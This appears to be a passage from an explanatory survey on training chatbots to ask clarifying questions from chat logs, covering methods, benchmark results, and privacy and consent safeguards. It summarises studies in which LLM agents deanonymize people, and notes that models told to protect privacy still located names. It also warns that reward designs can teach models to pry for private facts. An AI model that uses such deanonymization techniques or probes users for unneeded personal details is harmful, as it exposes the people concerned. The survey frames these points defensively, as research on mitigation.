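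| System | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after learning from example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with further training from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with further training on how each question turns out | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on outcomes scored four to six points higher than the ordinary reward model, which was trained on ratings of single replies. This supports the researchers' suspicion that such ratings are a poor way to judge questions.

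Some of the improvement may come from the simulated user. Llama2-7B's score on questions with only one answer rose from 25.4 to 38.3, even though those questions needed no clarification. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated user knew the answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have given strong hints.

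Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama2-7B that could choose between asking and answering asked about 56% of the time and had an F1 score of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices and 59.0% for a separate model trained only to make that decision. The version that could choose scored much lower than the one that always asked, but F1 doesn't account for the time users spend answering questions.

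The method is also hard to apply to a log, which usually contains only one person's wish for each request. If the group consists only of the tenant who wanted a gentle letter, a gentle direct answer scores the same as the question and wins the tie, so the model would learn to guess. A researcher would have to group similar requests from many users, such as all the letters to landlords about repairs, and score each candidate against the whole group's wishes. The group would still overrepresent people who complain, so questions might look more or less useful than they are.

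### Learning from experts' questions

In some logs, a human professional asks the questions that ordinary chatbots fail to ask. *Grounded in Reality* (2025), from Alibaba, describes Learn-to-Ask, a method that trains models on such conversations without a simulated user. It derives a reward for each turn from the rest of the recorded conversation, which shows what the expert went on to do.

In an invented medical example, a patient reports a cough, and a nurse asks how long it has lasted, then about fever, then about smoking, and then recommends an appointment. A researcher can pause the log after the first answer and have a model choose the next step. The rest of the log shows that the nurse still needed to know about fever and smoking, so the model would earn a reward for asking about either. After the answer about smoking, it would earn a reward for asking nothing more. The model learns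 both to ask questions and to judge whether it has enough information.

This turns a long conversation into many small decisions, each with a reward based on the log. The method doesn't need invented patient answers, so it avoids the faults of simulated users. But the model practises only at points that the expert nurse's conversation reached, so it never sees where a question of its own would have led. It also inherits the nurse's habits, including any tendency to forget useful questions.

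The researchers tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on real medical conversations and report that the method made them better at seeking information. They also deployed a trained model, which the 2025 paper reports outperformed human experts. The abstract of *Grounded in Reality* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that the model beat "an internal expert baseline" under professional audit in a large deployment, but the accompanying summary for general readers refers to "an existing expert system". That could be software, so it is unclear whether the model did better than people. The company also ran the evaluation itself.

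Even if the result holds, it applies most directly to work where a professional already asks good questions, such as taking a medical history. A researcher could apply the idea to chatbot logs by rewarding questions about details that the user revealed later, but the rewards would depend on the uncertain judgement that the user already had those details in mind.

### Hidden details from image captions

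*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* tested its trained assistant on people, but its hidden details come from very detailed image descriptions, not real requests. A language model split each description into separate details and weighted each by importance. The researchers then hid some of the details, more often the important ones, and a model rewrote the rest as a short request.

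The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, could then question a simulated user who had the full description. The assistant's reward was the total weight of the hidden details it recovered divided by the total weight of all hidden details. If the hidden details weigh 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the assistant recovers the first and last, the reward is 1.1 / 1.6, or 0.69. Some simulated users ran out of patience after a few questions, so the assistant had to ask about the most valuable details first.

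In a preregistered study, 76 people used the assistants in 456 sessions. They came significantly closer to a reference image with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn in simulation to ask questions and then do better with real people.

But the participants were trying to match a picture, so they had a clear goal they could check at any time, unlike people who form a view only after seeing a draft. The details that a model hid may also differ from those that people leave out on their own. Logs could help with weighting the details, because a user who bothers to correct one shows that it mattered to them, whereas the weights in this study were a language model's estimates.

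None of the studies described here trains a model to ask about hidden intents found in ordinary users' logs and then tests it on people pursuing their own goals. Such a study could train three copies of one model on the same trusted follow-ups: one on rewritten answers, one with a reward model, and one with scores for questions. People with a real letter or program to write would then each use one of the copies, or the original model with an instruction to ask about anything important that is unclear.

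The researchers would measure how often people kept the result without further changes, how long they spent, and whether they found the questions annoying. The instruction is an important control because it takes almost no effort. If it worked as well as training on questions recovered from logs, there would be little reason to collect the logs for that purpose.

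## Privacy and consent

A model trained on chats may later repeat something a user typed. Mining chats for hidden intents adds to that risk, because researchers look for the personal reasons behind requests, record them in one place, and then train a model to draw out more of them.

### What an intent record adds

In the landlord log, the user mentions the unpaid rent in one message and asks for Polish two messages later. The record behind the training episode lists both together with the heating problem. The record also lists rejected wishes, so it includes the request for Polish even though the researcher decided not to use it.

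Each detail a user reveals narrows down who they could be. WildChat gives a user's state as well as their messages. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state has five million adults, of whom 5% are behind on rent, 1% speak Polish and 1% have broken heating that month. About 250,000 people are behind on rent, but only about 25 fit all three descriptions if the details are unrelated. The landlord could recognise the tenant from the details alone.

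The attack in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to summarise a person's scattered posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts. An intent record is a small profile of the same kind, so anyone who obtains one can skip that step.

Researchers who mine later turns also look for what people left out of a request, sometimes because it was private. The tenant mentioned the rent only after the stern draft made it necessary. The checks for when a user formed a wish favour messages like this one. The researcher in the earlier example kept only the 74 of 220 requests that gave a personal reason, which raised the share of messages with such a reason from a third to all of them.

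Some methods also link one person's conversations. Linking the landlord letter to a chat about a job application, for example, could add the person's employer and profession to the record. Jin and colleagues used personas that each drew on at least three conversations. They asked only for preferences about replies, which should leave out most facts about a person's life, and they name privacy-preserving personalization as future work.

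Finally, the trained model may learn to ask for private information it doesn't need. If researchers reward it for each hidden detail it recovers, "Are you behind on rent?" could score higher than "Firm or friendly?", although the answer to the second question is enough to write the letter. People who answer the first question then add another private fact to the next log. The landlord record partly avoids this by scoring only the letter. However, its simulated user reveals the unpaid rent when the model asks how the tenant gets on with the landlord, so the model may still learn that personal questions are useful.

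### Tracing a record back to a person

Lermen and colleagues tested their attack on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each user and access to web search. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and gave the wrong name for 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because someone who links to LinkedIn isn't trying to stay anonymous.

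Closer to chat logs are the interviews Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) points out that the interviewer assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had described past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the matches correct, though nobody could fully verify them.

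*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). To measure success more exactly, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with known identities and public web pages. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Three models that anyone can download did so 15% to 28% of the time without web search, so keeping an attacker offline is not a complete defence.

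None of these studies measured the rate for ordinary chat users. It is probably much lower for tenants than for scientists, since few web pages list people who owe rent. Programmers are more exposed because SWE-chat links their sessions to code in public repositories, where a reader can often find the programmer's account without any attack.

An attacker can also recognise users by their writing. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 opening requests from each of 1,034 WildChat users. In each round of the test, the system learned from 16 requests by each of about 828 users, then tried to match new requests to their writers. It chose the right person 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess.

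That result overstates the danger. The writer was always one of the people whose conversations the system already had. When the system also had to reject strangers, and was set to make both kinds of error equally often, it accepted 42% of strangers and rejected 42% of the right people. Guessing would give 50%. Patel and colleagues also don't list the removal of repeated templates among their filters, so some matches may come from users who kept pasting the same text. Still, the test shows that a user's conversations can sometimes be linked after their identifier is deleted.

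### What users agreed to

WildChat's users gave permission twice (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The first screen covered collecting the chats, using them for research and product development, sharing or publishing them, and keeping them as long as necessary. A second window asked users to confirm that their data could be published or shared. This is stronger consent than most chat logs have, and it plausibly covers training models on the chats.

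It is less clear that users expected anyone to assemble a profile from their messages. Patel and colleagues say the same conversations were collected without users knowing they would be analyzed later. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users received free access to GPT-4 in exchange, and a tenant who is behind on rent has more reason than most to accept such an offer.

One person's consent doesn't cover anyone else. The landlord never agreed to appear in a dataset, and neither did the colleagues, friends and students whom users name when they paste in emails or ask the chatbot to write a reference. SWE-chat has a similar gap. Baumann and colleagues included only repositories whose developers had opted in and whose licences allowed redistribution, and Stanford's ethics board exempted the study from full review. But a licence to reuse code doesn't give the consent of a client whom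 the programmer complains about in a prompt.

Companies that mine conversations with their own chatbots rely on their terms of service for permission. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI and Google could train on consumer chats unless users switched the relevant setting off. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would ask consumers to choose. If they agreed, it would keep their chats for up to five years, compared with 30 days for most other users. By default, none of the three companies trained on business customers' data. According to OpenAI's help pages, if a user who had opted out rated a reply, the company could still train on the whole conversation. These terms change often, so researchers should check the version that applied when the user wrote each message.

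Regulators have not given a general answer on whether developers may train AI models on personal data without consent. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said developers may be able to do so if they have a legitimate interest, need the data for it, and don't override people's rights. That test considers what people could reasonably expect, so a record of facts they held back at first seems harder to defend than a record of their requests. The board also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

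The US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to allow AI training on data it already held. A company that began mining old chats after such a change would be taking that risk.

### Whose intents remain after people opt out

People with something to hide have more reason to opt out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tenants are behind on rent, and 80% of them want a gentle letter, compared with 17.5% of the other 800. In total, 300 tenants (30%) want one. If half of the tenants who are behind opt out, along with a tenth of the rest, 820 remain. Of those, 100 (about 12%) are behind on rent, and the share who want a gentle letter falls to about 25%.

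A model trained on the remaining chats would overestimate how many tenants a stern letter suits. The missing chats come disproportionately from the tenants who would benefit most from being asked what tone they want. Weighting the remaining chats could correct for this if the researcher knew how many of the missing tenants were in arrears, but finding out would mean reading the chats those tenants had withheld.

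A better remedy is to pay volunteers to write about such situations and explain clearly how researchers will use the results. Volunteers can protect themselves further by inventing the details, although an invented debt may not affect a person's requests the way a real one does.

### Removing names, keys and addresses

Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in ten languages. They used Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that finds personal details, with the language-processing library SpaCy and their own rules. Baumann and colleagues followed the same approach for SWE-chat, then used TruffleHog to search for access keys, passwords and other credentials.

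Clean-up tools miss many personal details. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,000 English conversations from WildChat after its clean-up, and a commercial detector still found personal details in more than 70% of users' queries. That figure exaggerates the harm, because the detector counted characters in stories and the names of organisations, and sometimes mistook code for a web address. However, the conversations also contained real people's email addresses and one real passport number.

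Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that the usual categories of personal detail don't cover. The landlord conversation also contains sensitive information but no name, number or password, so "Softer, I'm behind on rent and don't want to annoy him" would probably pass through all these filters unchanged.

WildChat also replaces each user's internet address with a *hash*, a string of characters computed from it. The same address always gives the same hash, so a reader can group conversations by hash. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that hashes and browser details could link one user's chats. Unless the publisher mixes a secret value into the calculation, an attacker can also recover an address of the older, shorter type by hashing all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses and looking for a match.

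Hashes can also link conversations from different people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used hashes to follow users in the enlarged WildChat. To exclude shared networks, it dropped addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 677,000 conversations, but the paper still interprets results about individual users with caution. A wrong link could put one flatmate's debt and another's job application in the same intent record.

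Researchers can use the hash to separate training users from test users and to limit how much of the data comes from any one user, then delete the hash and give each episode a random number.

### When removing a detail destroys the episode

Researchers can delete a private detail if the episode doesn't need it. In the landlord record, the hidden intent is a gentle letter, and the unpaid rent is only the reason the user wants one. With the rent deleted, a model can still ask about tone, get an answer and write a letter that a judge can score.

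Other episodes depend on the private fact. A different tenant might follow up with "Say my daughter has asthma and the cold makes it worse". If the illness is removed from the conversation, there is nothing for the model to uncover, and it might even get a full score for a letter that leaves out the tenant's strongest argument.

The researcher can instead rewrite the episode with invented particulars that play the same part. All the examples in the table are invented.

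| User's message | With the private detail deleted | With the private detail rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "Softer, I'm behind on rent and don't want to annoy him" | "Softer": the episode still works | "Softer, he's just done me a favour and I don't want to annoy him" |
| "He doesn't read English, put it in Polish" | "Put it in another language": the simulated user can't say which | "He doesn't read English, put it in Portuguese" |
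| "Say my daughter has asthma and the cold makes it worse" | "Say why the cold matters": the hidden intent is gone | "Say my father has a heart condition and the cold is dangerous for him" |

In the last row, rewriting keeps the useful question of whether anyone at home is at particular risk from the cold. A substitute that changed the question would spoil the episode. For instance, a father with a broken leg would give the landlord less reason to hurry.

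Rewriting protects people better than deleting names does, but not completely. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of artificial interviews that attackers had previously identified, and at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the person. A researcher should therefore change several details together so that no true combination remains.

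Keeping the opening request word for word is a harder choice, because it also preserves the user's style. When Patel and colleagues replaced some adjectives and adverbs with synonyms, their system recognised writers almost as often as before. A complete paraphrase lowered its success from 64.2% to 42.9%, which is still far above chance. A short request such as "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating" reveals little style, so the researcher can keep it. The researcher needs to rewrite longer and more distinctive requests, then check that the new version doesn't reveal the hidden intent.

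It is better to use a restricted copy of the log to judge when each wish arose, and to remove personal details afterwards. Suppose someone deletes every personal reason before the researcher judges the cases. All 220 requests for a softer letter then look the same, and each has a 0.68 probability of reflecting an original wish, just above the two-thirds threshold. The researcher keeps all of them, and 70 (32%) are false. With the reasons visible, the researcher would have kept 74, of which 14 (19%) were false. If the details must be removed first, a marker such as "[personal reason]" at least shows that the user gave one.

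### Summaries and differential privacy

Sometimes a researcher doesn't need individual records. To score questions with the method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, it may be enough to know that seven in ten tenants want a stern letter and the other three want a gentle one. The researcher can publish those shares for groups above a minimum size, then invent tenants in the same proportions.

Reporting on small groups can still expose individuals. If one table covers 20 tenants and another covers the same group without its one Polish speaker, subtracting one from the other reveals that person's answer. A language model that writes the summary may also include an unusual detail. Broad groups avoid both problems, but they leave out the rare wishes that a model is least likely to guess.

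*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result or a trained model. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, meets the standard if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every possible set of results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, a result that had a 1% chance without the tenant's data has at most about a 2.7% chance with it.

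To train a model this way, researchers cap how far each person's examples can move the model at each step and then add random noise. The guarantee must cover all of a person's episodes together. If a tenant contributed ten episodes and each had its own guarantee with an ε of 1, the combined ε could be 10. The limit would then be a factor of about 22,000, which is too loose to offer much protection.

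Noise also hides rare intents along with the people who hold them. At an ε of 0.5, a standard way of publishing a count adds noise of about three in either direction. A count of 220 tenants who want softer letters would hardly change, but a count of one Polish-speaking tenant in arrears would be hidden by the noise. Differential privacy doesn't protect the episode files, since annotators, labelling models and the simulated user still read them. It also doesn't stop the finished model from asking people about their debts.

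### Checks before using an episode

A researcher can run these checks on each episode, starting in the restricted copy of the log:

1. **Permission.** Confirm that the terms in force when the user wrote the messages allow this use, and that the user hasn't since opted out or deleted the chat. Check too that the terms of any outside company whose model labels the log allow the researcher to send it the messages.
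2. **Other people.** Remove or rewrite facts about anyone who didn't agree to take part, such as the landlord.
3. **Need.** Delete each personal detail in turn and see whether a model can still discover the hidden intent and whether the same letters still pass. If so, leave the detail out. In the landlord record, this removes the unpaid rent and the rejected request for Polish.
4. **Rewriting.** Replace the private details that the episode does need, and check that the same question still draws them out. Delete the user's original words from the "Source" field, which would otherwise undo the work.
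5. **Questions.** Give no extra reward for a private fact when a less personal question would produce an equally good letter.
6. **Attack.** Ask a model with web search to identify the person from the rewritten episode. Do this only after rewriting, because the searches themselves send details to another company. Read the search results as well as the answer. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, 37% of the responses that withheld the name came after the model had already found it. A failed attack doesn't prove that the episode is safe, since a later attacker may have a better model or know the tenant.
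7. **Release.** Decide separately whether to train on the episode and whether to publish it. A company can delete an episode from its own files, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.
8. **Withdrawal.** Keep a locked list that connects each episode to its source conversation, so that if the user withdraws, the researcher can delete the episode and leave it out of the next training run.
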